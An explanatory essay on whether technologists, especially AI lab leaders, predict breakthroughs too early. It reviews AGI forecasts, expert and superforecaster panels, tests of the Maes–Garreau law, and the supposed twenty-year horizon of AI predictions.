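# How well technologists have predicted breakthroughs in their own fields

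## The claim and what it takes to test it

Technological forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, or what it will be able to do by a given year. Much of it consists of timeline predictions, which give a date for an arrival or a number of years until it. Some forecasters are insiders, who work on the technology itself, such as fusion physicists forecasting fusion or AI laboratory employees forecasting AI. Others are generalists, who have no special training in the field and rely on general forecasting skill and the outcomes of similar past cases. The best-tested generalists are the superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions.

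Many people believe that insiders tend to predict breakthroughs earlier than they arrive, an error called overprediction. (Underprediction is the reverse.) The belief now matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most tasks a human mind can. The heads of the leading laboratories expect AGI within a few years. Most other forecasters expect it decades from now, and some of them cite insiders' supposed overprediction as a reason to disregard the early dates.

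### The present gap in dates

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told TIME that the company will have a system he would call AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads research there, estimated that the company is about 80% of the way there, though Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had estimated five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic projected in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would come within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

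Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel on AI, made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

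Both years apply only if more than half of the panel comes to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute asked how likely that is, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. A forecaster who gave the experts' median answer to each question would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and the chance would pass 50% between 2050 and 2065. The same forecaster would put it at about 20% by 2039, so the panel does not dismiss an early arrival. The institute's next round, in May and June 2026, asked other questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers.

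This gap is between the laboratory leaders and everyone else, not between experts and generalists. On the 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters nearly agree, and the superforecasters' forecasts are slightly earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes similar forecasts from both groups on most questions in an earlier round on AI research. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first full account of the panel, that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

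### Why generalists distrust the builders' dates

The fullest written reasons come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For one question, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to unmask the machine), answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI specialists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, collected the arguments behind these forecasts from the teams' summaries, so some may come from experts on the teams rather than superforecasters.

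One team wrote that the predictions of AI experts and enthusiasts "have erred on the side of extreme optimism". Another noted that experts in any field are typically optimistic about how fast it will progress. A third concluded that in a field with so much uncertainty and no real experts, people who argue for an early AGI deserve less weight.

Together, such remarks make a serious argument. It starts from a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. Here, that class is earlier announcements that human-level AI was near. The base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome occurred in that class, looks poor. One team observed that the idea of AI is about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions in that time failed to allow for the obstacles. An insider will reply that today's systems are far more impressive than anything before them, but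 earlier methods also brought dramatic gains and then ran into their limits, and a person on the steep part of an S-shaped curve cannot tell from the curve where it will flatten. Building AI systems also doesn't teach anyone how fast the whole field moves. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, makes this point about AI researchers, who can publish as specialists in one type of algorithm without being good at judging broad trends. A generalist who accepts all this starts from the base rate and moves only a little towards the insider's date.

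The argument does not depend on insiders being dishonest, though their motives may strengthen it. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

The steps are not equally strong. A lack of forecasting skill is a reason to expect large errors, but not to expect predictions that are too early. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Some of the tournament's teams looked at predictions of particular AI milestones instead of human-level AI and saw the opposite pattern, with progress "often ahead of expert predictions". One team recommended deferring somewhat to people who had studied the question for a long time. The evidence on the sceptical side was thin. The team that called past predictions "excessively optimistic", while stressing that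 this is not always so, cited a Wikipedia list of AI predictions and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that technologists' dates deserve no trust may mean that insiders predict too early on average, that they predict worse than outsiders, or that their predictions carry no information, so that hearing one should not change anyone's estimate. Each claim needs its own measurement. Earliness is the average error, counting early and late errors as opposites, so a prediction five years early and one five years late cancel out. Accuracy is the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. Information depends on whether technologies with later predicted dates tend to arrive later.

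A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Insiders and outsiders each estimate how many years four technologies will take. The outsiders know only that such technologies take about 25 years, so they answer 25 each time.

| Technology | Insiders' estimate | Outsiders' estimate | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| B | 15 years | 25 years | 20 years |
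| C | 24 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| D | 33 years | 25 years | 40 years |

The insiders' estimates are too early for all four technologies, by 5.5 years on average. The outsiders' estimates have no overall bias because their early and late errors cancel, but they miss by ten years on average, nearly twice as much as the insiders' estimates. Only the insiders put the technologies in the right order. A reader who knew of the insiders' bias and added 5.5 years to each of their estimates would miss by only one year on average.

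Now suppose the insiders had said one, two, three and four years. They would miss by 22.5 years on average, much worse than the outsiders, but their predictions would still be informative, because multiplying each by ten gives the exact answer. In practice nobody knows the right correction in advance, so a forecaster has to estimate it from earlier cases and hope that it stays stable.

So the three claims call for different responses. If insiders are merely early, the remedy is to add years to their dates. If they are also less accurate than outsiders, outsiders deserve more weight. Ignoring insiders makes sense only if their predictions carry no information. The size of the correction also matters. Moving Hassabis's estimate of two to three years to the superforecasters' 2047 would multiply it by roughly seven to ten. Real forecasts can show the same pattern as the invented example. In *Recent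 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that over the previous 18 months AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a complete list of predictions, or at least one gathered without regard to how the predictions turned out. Kurzweil's forecasts do not qualify, because people remember them for their boldness. Using such forecasts risks a selection effect, in which the cases we see are not typical of all those that exist. Suppose that ten out of 100 researchers expect some technology within a decade, while the other ninety expect it much later or decline to guess. Journalists quote the ten. Thirty years later, a writer looking for failed predictions finds the same ten in the archives and concludes that researchers predict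 too early, when only a tenth of them did. Selection can also make insiders look better at predicting than they are, since a successful company has an incentive to remind the public of its founder's daring forecast.

The predicted event needs a definition that stays fixed until the prediction is scored, and someone other than the forecaster must apply it. Current AGI predictions fall well short of this. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but Altman's prediction is about a system that he himself would call AGI. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1912 to see whether it can derive general relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the verdict to a majority of its panel, but a footnote in its post describes the target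 differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Altman could be right in 2026, Hassabis in 2029 and the panel in 2050, each by their own standard.

The 2022 tournament suggests how much the wording matters. Superforecasters' median date for the four-part test was 2060. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and the same superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters in the survey rated AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, while about 38% agreed with the bare statement that AGI will arise within the next 50 years.

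Probabilistic forecasts have to be checked differently, because a single outcome cannot refute them. If AGI has not arrived by 2039, that does not prove wrong an expert who gave it a 20% chance of arriving by then. Such forecasts can instead be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should occur. Measuring this requires many forecasts with numerical probabilities, so a statement like "could arrive by 2028" cannot be scored.

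### Ten predictions under five rules

Last, a test needs a rule for unresolved predictions, which can't be scored yet because their date is still ahead or their wording doesn't settle the outcome. A related problem is that when the date has passed and the technology still hasn't arrived, the prediction has clearly failed, but the size of its error is still growing. Here are ten invented predictions, each about a different technology, as they stand in 2026.

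| Prediction | Predicted year | Situation in 2026 | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2005 | arrived in 2008 | 3 |
| 2 | 2010 | arrived in 2009 | −1 |
| 3 | 2012 | arrived in 2016 | 4 |
| 4 | 2015 | arrived in 2015 | 0 |
| 5 | 2018 | arrived in 2017 | −1 |
| 6 | 2014 | not here | at least 12 |
| 7 | 2016 | not here | at least 10 |
| 8 | 2020 | prototype in 2019, no product | −1, or at least 6 |
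| 9 | 2035 | not here | unknown |
| 10 | 2040 | not here | unknown |

The score depends heavily on what the scorer does with the last five.

| Rule | Share too early | Average years too early |
|---|---|---|
| Count only clear arrivals | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Add the two overdue predictions at their delay so far | 4 of 7 | 3.9 |
| Add the disputed one as well, as a failure | 5 of 8 | 4.1 |
| Accept the prototype, and assume that 9 and 10 will come on time | 4 of 10 | 2.6 |
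| Treat everything without a clear arrival as a failure | 7 of 10 | cannot be computed |

From the same list, a defender of the insiders could report an average error of one year, and a critic could report that seven predictions in ten failed. Counting only clear arrivals is the more tempting mistake because it looks rigorous, but it leaves out the worst misses, the technologies that never came. Treating every undelivered technology as a failure counts some predictions as wrong before their dates have arrived. The defensible approach is to include overdue predictions with their errors marked "at least", list predictions 9 and 10 as unscored, and score the disputed case both ways. The scorer should also choose the rule before looking at the results.

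Predictions of AGI pose an added difficulty because AGI is a single event that, by the panel's definition, has not happened. Until it does, a dated prediction of it can be shown wrong only by being too early. Suppose 100 people each name a different year from 1977 to 2076. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, fifty of them have missed, all by predicting it too early. If it then arrives in 2027, one person is right and the other 49 predicted it too late, so the group as a whole had almost no bias. Someone who counted only the dates that had passed by the end of 2026 would have found that every one was too early. A complete list of predictions avoids this problem because it includes the dates that have not yet passed. If ninety of the 100 had named years before 2000, the group would clearly have predicted AGI too early, whenever it arrived.

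## Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

One popular explanation for early dates is the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people who hope for a technology expect it to arrive just before they die. If forecasters really chose their dates this way, their predictions of human-level AI would depend on when they were born and provide no information about AI. An easy way to test this is to compare each predicted date with the forecaster's age.

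### Where the law came from

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at a technology and art conference in Linz, Austria. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death through mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and compared each predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose account Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints, later wrote that the years matched for every one of them.

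According to Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, so nobody can check this. Even a perfect match could have arisen without any wish to survive. Suppose her colleagues were all about forty in 1993, and the same arguments about computer speed had convinced them that uploading would take thirty years. They would all have predicted 2023, around the time they turned seventy. To distinguish hope from shared opinion, a researcher needs predictors of widely different ages.

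Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, turned the observation into a law. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope and extended it to other technologies that people find plausible. Kelly defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law holds that most of the favourable predictions about future technology are for dates no later than that point. He suggested that people struggle to imagine the world after they die, so the futures they can picture tend to lie within their own lives. This explanation doesn't require a fear of death.

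This wording is weaker than what Maes observed. The strong form of the law holds that predicted dates fall near the end of the predictor's life, while the weak form holds only that they fall within it. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty satisfies the weak form by predicting AI in 5, 20 or 49 years, but only the last fits the strong form. Almost any date a young predictor would bother to announce therefore satisfies the weak form, including a correct one. The AGI dates of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei satisfy it too, since even the longest, the five to ten years that Hassabis gave in December 2025, runs only to 2035. Those dates don't fit the strong form, because none of the three men will be near eighty by then.

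With a researcher's help, Kelly gathered all the predictions he could find of the Singularity, a moment when superhuman AI changes the world beyond anything people can imagine, and compared them with the predictors' birth dates. In half of the cases, the Singularity would come before the predictor died. This falls short of the "most" that the law claims, and Kelly reached half only by assuming that everyone lives to 100, whereas Maes had used 70. For a forty-year-old, raising the limit from 70 to 100 doubles the number of years in which a prediction supports the law.

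His baby boomer example is even looser. Kelly observed that people expected several large changes around 2040, including the Singularity, the peak of the world's population and China's economy overtaking America's. He linked this to the boomers, most of whom should be dead by then. But a peak in world population would not save anyone's life, and he also put the boomers' birth at about 1950 and their lifespan at about eighty years, which gives 2030 rather than 2040.

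### The predictions collected in 2012

A much better set of dates came from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It paid researchers to search the literature for public predictions about AI made since the 1950s. They found 257, of which 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and using his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

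In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of these predictions, and they calculated the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death. If the strong form of the law were true, most of the gaps should be close to zero. Twelve of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

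A share of 22% is hard to interpret without knowing what share would occur by coincidence. An earlier, smaller analysis by Kaj Sotala makes this easier to judge, because he listed every value in a comment under Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* (2012). Sotala assumed that everyone lives to eighty, or to their current age if they were already older. He kept only each person's earliest prediction, so that a few people who had made several would not dominate, which left 37 values. A negative value means that AI was predicted to arrive before the predictor's death.

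| Predicted arrival of AI | Years from expected death | Number |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years before death | −41, −41, −39, −28, −26, −24 | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | −20, −18, −12 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 years before | −10, −10, −9, −8, −8, −7 | 6 |
| Within 5 years either way | −5, 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years after | 8, 9 | 2 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 11, 16, 19, 20 | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 30, 34, 51, 51, 52, 59, 75, 82, 96, 184 | 10 |

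Of the 37 predictions, six (16%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, 14 (38%) within ten, and 16 more than twenty years away from it. Sixteen people expected AI before their expected death, two in the same year, and 19 afterwards.

The weak form of the law also fits the data poorly. Sotala tested it on a larger group, adding predictions by people whose ages he did not know but who would obviously be dead by the dates they gave. Just under half of the predictions (31 of 65) placed AI within the predictor's lifetime. When he counted each person once, 19 of 46 did. The list of 37 leaves out nine of those 46 people, presumably because he had no ages for them, so it slightly overstates the support for the law.

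### What coincidence would produce

Even if age had no influence on people's dates, some predictions would still land near the predictor's death. We can't calculate exactly how many without the ages and dates behind Sotala's list, which gives only the gaps between them. In an invented example, five people aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 all expect to live to 80, and each is paired with each of five predictions, which place AI 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years away. The table shows how many years after the person's death AI would arrive, again with a minus sign for arrivals before it.

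| Age (years left) | AI in 10 years | In 20 | In 30 | In 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (50) | −40 | −30 | −20 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 (40) | −30 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 60 |
| 50 (30) | −20 | −10 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| 60 (20) | −10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 70 (10) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 90 |

Four of the 25 pairs (16%) put AI within five years of death, and ten (40%) put it within ten. Nine pairs put AI before death and twelve put it after. These shares are very close to those in Sotala's list, partly by luck, since a different choice of round numbers would have changed them somewhat. Still, a figure of around 16% needs no special explanation. Most adults have between ten and sixty years left to live, and a large share of AI predictions fall in the same range, so some are bound to coincide.

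The result also depends on the assumed lifespan. If we measure from the seventieth birthday, as Maes did, eight of the 37 predictions fall within five years of it, compared with six for the eightieth, because a small clump of predictions lies between five and twelve years before the eightieth. A believer in the law could say that these people left themselves a few years' margin. Armstrong noticed a hint of the same pattern in Sotala's plot, where fifty-year-olds seemed slightly more likely to place AI just within their lifetimes, though he called the effect very weak. A more mundane explanation is that more than a third of the predictions in the database put AI roughly 15 to 25 years away. A 55-year-old who gives that answer, for whatever reason, has named a date between their seventieth and eightieth birthdays.

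### Age against years to AI

Comparing each person's age with the number of years they predict uses all the predictions, while counting near misses uses only those that fall close to the predictor's death. Under the strong form, someone who expects to live to eighty will predict that AI arrives at about the time they reach that age, so a thirty-year-old should say fifty years and a seventy-year-old ten. If everyone followed this rule exactly, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation between age and wait would be −1. A correlation of zero would mean that age doesn't help in guessing the wait.

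AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a correlation of −0.017. AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and effects of human-level AI, had first cleaned the data by removing survey results listed as single predictions, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few predictions its researchers knew of, which brought the total from 95 to 65. Sotala had seen a related pattern in his own plots, where younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. One would expect this if people of all ages choose from the same range of answers, because younger people have more years left to live.

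Real people would not follow the rule exactly, so the strong form has to allow for some scatter. If the spread of ages, measured as a standard deviation, is *s* years, and people miss their own expected death by a random amount with a standard deviation of *m* years, the correlation will be

−*s* / √(*s*² + *m*²).

With ages spread by 15 years and misses of ten years, this correlation comes to −0.83. The data clearly rule that out. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is about −0.26 to 0.23 if AI Impacts knew the ages behind all 65 predictions, or −0.34 to 0.31 if it knew only 37 ages.

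A much weaker tendency to predict AI near the end of one's own life could go undetected. The values in Sotala's list have a standard deviation of about 45 years. If people aimed at their own deaths but missed by that much, the correlation would be about −0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 37 predictions. Such a tendency would hardly amount to predicting AI "just in time", though, because the predictions would typically miss by 45 years.

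It is also possible that a minority follows the law closely. If one predictor in ten picked the year of their own expected death and the others behaved as in the invented example, about 24% of predictions would fall within five years of death, close to the 22% that Armstrong and Sotala found. Their result is compatible with a true share of about 13% to 34%, which rules out the idea that most people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives.

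These analyses all use versions of one database, so they aren't three independent refutations. The people in the database also chose to speak publicly, and as one reader commented under Armstrong's post, people are more likely to think the timing of AI worth discussing if they believe it is near. The weak form failed even though this selection effect should have favored it by adding short predictions to the database.

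### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce this problem because the organisers write to everyone who published at a given conference, whether or not they have made a public prediction. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years.

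The 45-year average fits the strong form, but it hides a large disagreement. The respondents had begun their doctorates about nine years earlier on average, so a typical one was probably in their early or middle thirties and would be nearly eighty 45 years later. But researchers who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected a wait of 30 years, while those who had done so in North America expected 74. Differences in lifespan don't come close to explaining that 44-year gap.

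Grace and colleagues also found that seniority, which they measured as years since the start of the doctorate, did not predict the answers after they controlled for gender, citations, region and question wording. More senior researchers expected a slightly longer wait, the opposite of what the strong form requires, but the estimate was smaller than its standard error (0.097 compared with 0.131, on a logarithmic scale).

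The test was not very sensitive because most respondents were young. A 33-year-old researcher has 47 years left and a 41-year-old has 39, so under the strong form the older one should expect a wait only 17% shorter. An effect of that size is near the limit of what this survey could detect.

A 2019 survey found a slight tendency the other way. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed the forecasts of 296 researchers from the same two conferences. Those who had finished their first degree longer ago expected a somewhat shorter wait, as the law predicts, but this estimate was also too uncertain to count for much (−0.089, with a standard error of 0.077). They warn that even the factors that looked significant in this analysis, such as studying in Asia, would not remain so after correcting for the number of factors tested.

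Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey, and matched the old and new answers of 49 of them. This allows a more direct test of the strong form, although they did not design it as one. A person's expected year of death barely changes in three years, so under the strong form the predicted date should stay about the same and the wait should shrink by about three years. Instead, the group's date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, and the wait grew by about eleven years. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant and could be noise, but it does not suggest that these researchers' predictions were tied to a fixed year.

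*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the dates moved sharply in the opposite direction four years later. Its 2023 survey used the 2016 definition and drew 1,714 answers to this question. The date for a 50% chance was 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Changes in respondents' life expectancy can't explain a 13-year shift in one year, so something else must have moved their forecasts.

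For 2025 and 2026 there is little evidence beyond impressions. A reader of *2025 in ai predictions*, an annual review on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether older people, mostly researchers, tend to expect AI progress to come later, which would be the reverse of the strong form. But the reader gave no count, and the review covers only the predictions its author happened to come across. Nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of recent AI forecast dates with the forecasters' ages.

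### Technologies that could save the predictor's life

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* sets out a defense of the law. If people choose dates out of a wish to avoid death, the effect should be strongest for technologies that could save them directly, such as uploading and arguably the Singularity. Human-level AI does not save anyone by itself, so Maes could have been right about uploading even though Armstrong and Sotala found no such effect in predictions about AI.

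The reply is coherent but has almost no evidence. The only evidence on uploading is Brooks's recollection of a talk. The evidence on the Singularity is Kelly's search, but if hope influenced predictions as strongly as in Brooks's account, Kelly should have found that far more than half of his predictors expected to live to see it, especially if they are assumed to live to 100. The reply also narrows the law considerably, since Kelly and Garreau meant it to cover technology in general.

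The people who inspired the law also linked uploading closely to AI. By Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately. Anyone who believes this expects AI to save them, so hope should also bias their predicted date for AI towards the end of their life. Such people may be the minority that the 2012 data cannot rule out.

One test would be to ask predictors whether they expect AI to extend their own lives, then check whether the dates given by those who say yes depend on their ages. A better test would be to ask the same people to date both uploading and a technology that seems equally distant but wouldn't benefit them personally. If only the uploading dates followed people's ages, hope would be the likely cause. If both did, Kelly's other explanation, that people can't picture a world without themselves, would fit better.

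AI Impacts treats the failure of the Maes–Garreau law as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly determine the dates people predict for AI. That inference is reasonable if the wish is to survive, but people have other reasons to want AI soon. A founder who needs investors has as much reason to name an early date at thirty as at sixty, so comparing predicted dates with ages would not reveal this motive. AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

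## Has AI always been predicted about twenty years ahead?

Forecasters who don't date AI by their own lifespans may still habitually place it about the same number of years away as time passes. In this constant-distance pattern, people in 1970 expect AI around 1990, and people in 1990 expect it around 2010. Critics say the same of predictions about fusion power. Armstrong and Sotala give the usual explanation, which is that a date 15 to 25 years away is close enough for researchers to claim that their work will matter soon, but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong in their current career.

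To establish that AI has always been predicted about twenty years ahead, we need evidence that people made this prediction in every period and that it reflected the view of the field as a whole, not only of those who like to announce dates.

### The cluster in the 2012 database

The main evidence comes from the same 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used to test the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, and the way he did this affects how far ahead the predictions appear to be. He took the midpoint of a range, and the median expert's date where a source pooled several opinions. When someone dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

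AI Impacts points out that using midpoints can exaggerate disagreement. The method can place someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" 50 years apart from someone who expects it "within about 100 years", though they probably don't disagree by that much. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived. In its cleaned version of the database, this gives a median of 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method. That seven-year difference is large relative to the supposed cluster, which is only ten years wide.

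Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. About twenty years was therefore the most popular answer, but it accounted for only 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) puts the standard deviation of the predicted dates at 26 years, even after excluding those beyond 2100.

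Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed a similar cluster. Armstrong and Sotala thought this suggested that newer predictions may suffer from the same errors. But until AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed counts as a failure, so the similarity suggests only that earlier forecasters predicted similar waits, not that the newer dates are wrong. The comparison also favours short waits, because a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it expected AI in less than about 22 years.

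AI Impacts tested more directly whether the predicted wait for AI had stayed constant, by comparing predictions from before and after 2000. The correlation between the date of a prediction and its wait was slightly positive, at 0.13. It would have been negative if everyone had aimed at one fixed year, because the wait would have shrunk as that year approached. The shares of earlier and later forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

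This fits a constant distance, but only over a short period, because forecasters made most of these predictions within twenty years of one another. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy traced many published forecasts to their original sources. He found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI in the collection made from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The claim that AI has "always" been about twenty years ahead therefore depends on a few early forecasts and many recent ones. The early forecasts also differ from the rest, since all six from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

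### A mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded from the similar shares of experts and non-experts that if AI researchers give the same dates as journalists and amateurs, their training apparently adds nothing to their predictions. This would have been good evidence that insiders' predictions carry no information.

Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison did not separate experts from non-experts. The public spreadsheet doesn't record whether a predictor is an expert. Eight of its columns record how the person reached the prediction, and one of these, "expert authority", seems to cover both experts who relied on their own unexplained intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. That label is on 62 predictions and absent from 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala's paper counted as experts and non-experts.

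An AI researcher who supported a date with a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, appear in both groups. Kaj Sotala, who had coded the data, confirmed the mistake in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two authors. The 2014 paper repeats the finding, which is also invalid there. The error does not affect the overall cluster, because 34 of the 95 predictions lie in the band regardless of who made them.

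Sotala maintains that three things still support the broader conclusion that experts predict AI dates badly: the predictions disagree widely, many have failed, and psychologists have found that expertise develops poorly on tasks like this one. The disagreement guarantees large errors, since dates fifty years apart cannot both be nearly right. The failures are weaker evidence, since no prediction could have come true by 2012. The psychological argument is probably the best. People become good at judgements that they make repeatedly and whose results they soon see, and nobody has had such feedback on dates for human-level AI. But none of this shows that AI researchers do no better than other people, which was the finding that the error invalidated.

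### What each group predicted

AI Impacts had sorted its cleaned version of the database by occupation, separating researchers who work on AGI from other AI researchers. Armstrong used these groups to replace the faulty comparison, and Grace published his results. The table also includes AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
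|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year band twice as often as other AI researchers, and their median date was 18 years earlier. This may be partly because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

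These groups are very small, though. The percentages fit seven of 13 AGI researchers, six of 22 other AI researchers, seven of 15 futurists and one of eight others. A difference as large as the one between the two groups of researchers would arise by chance about one time in six. AI Impacts also had not checked whether the AGI researchers simply made their predictions earlier in the period since 2000.

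Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. The preference is slight among ordinary AI researchers. Six of their predictions fell in this band, compared with the three or four expected if their predictions for the next 75 years had been spread evenly. The overall cluster also looks weaker than in the original paper, since the same 36% now falls in a fifteen-year band instead of a ten-year one. It seems to be mostly AGI researchers and futurists who habitually say "twenty years".

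### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts compared the database with seven surveys of similar groups to see whether people who speak publicly about AI predict earlier dates. In three surveys, the median predicted date was later than in the comparable statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range the statements suggested. AI Impacts concluded that public statements give dates about a decade earlier than surveys do.

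The 23-year difference is a rough estimate because it comes from comparing a survey of people outside AI with a handful of public predictions, and one set of interviews appears on both sides of the comparison. The true gap may be larger. Surveys usually ask for the date by which AI is 50% likely to exist, but a person who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 may privately think it more likely than not by 2045, and the database can record only 2060.

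The people in the database also knew one another. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who had talked on the same mailing lists since the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search for predictions, had also created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. The same answer from 18 friends who have discussed a question for years is much weaker evidence of what people think than it would be from 18 strangers.

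### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

Early forecasts gave AI research its reputation for overly optimistic predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after his prediction. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

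The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates repeatedly, which makes him the clearest example of a receding forecast.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | a really useful artificial brain around 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | an explosion of machine-led science in 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | up to 35 |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine around 1994 | 24 |

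Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved fifteen years later, so the predicted wait grew by about four years, although he was not describing exactly the same machine each time.

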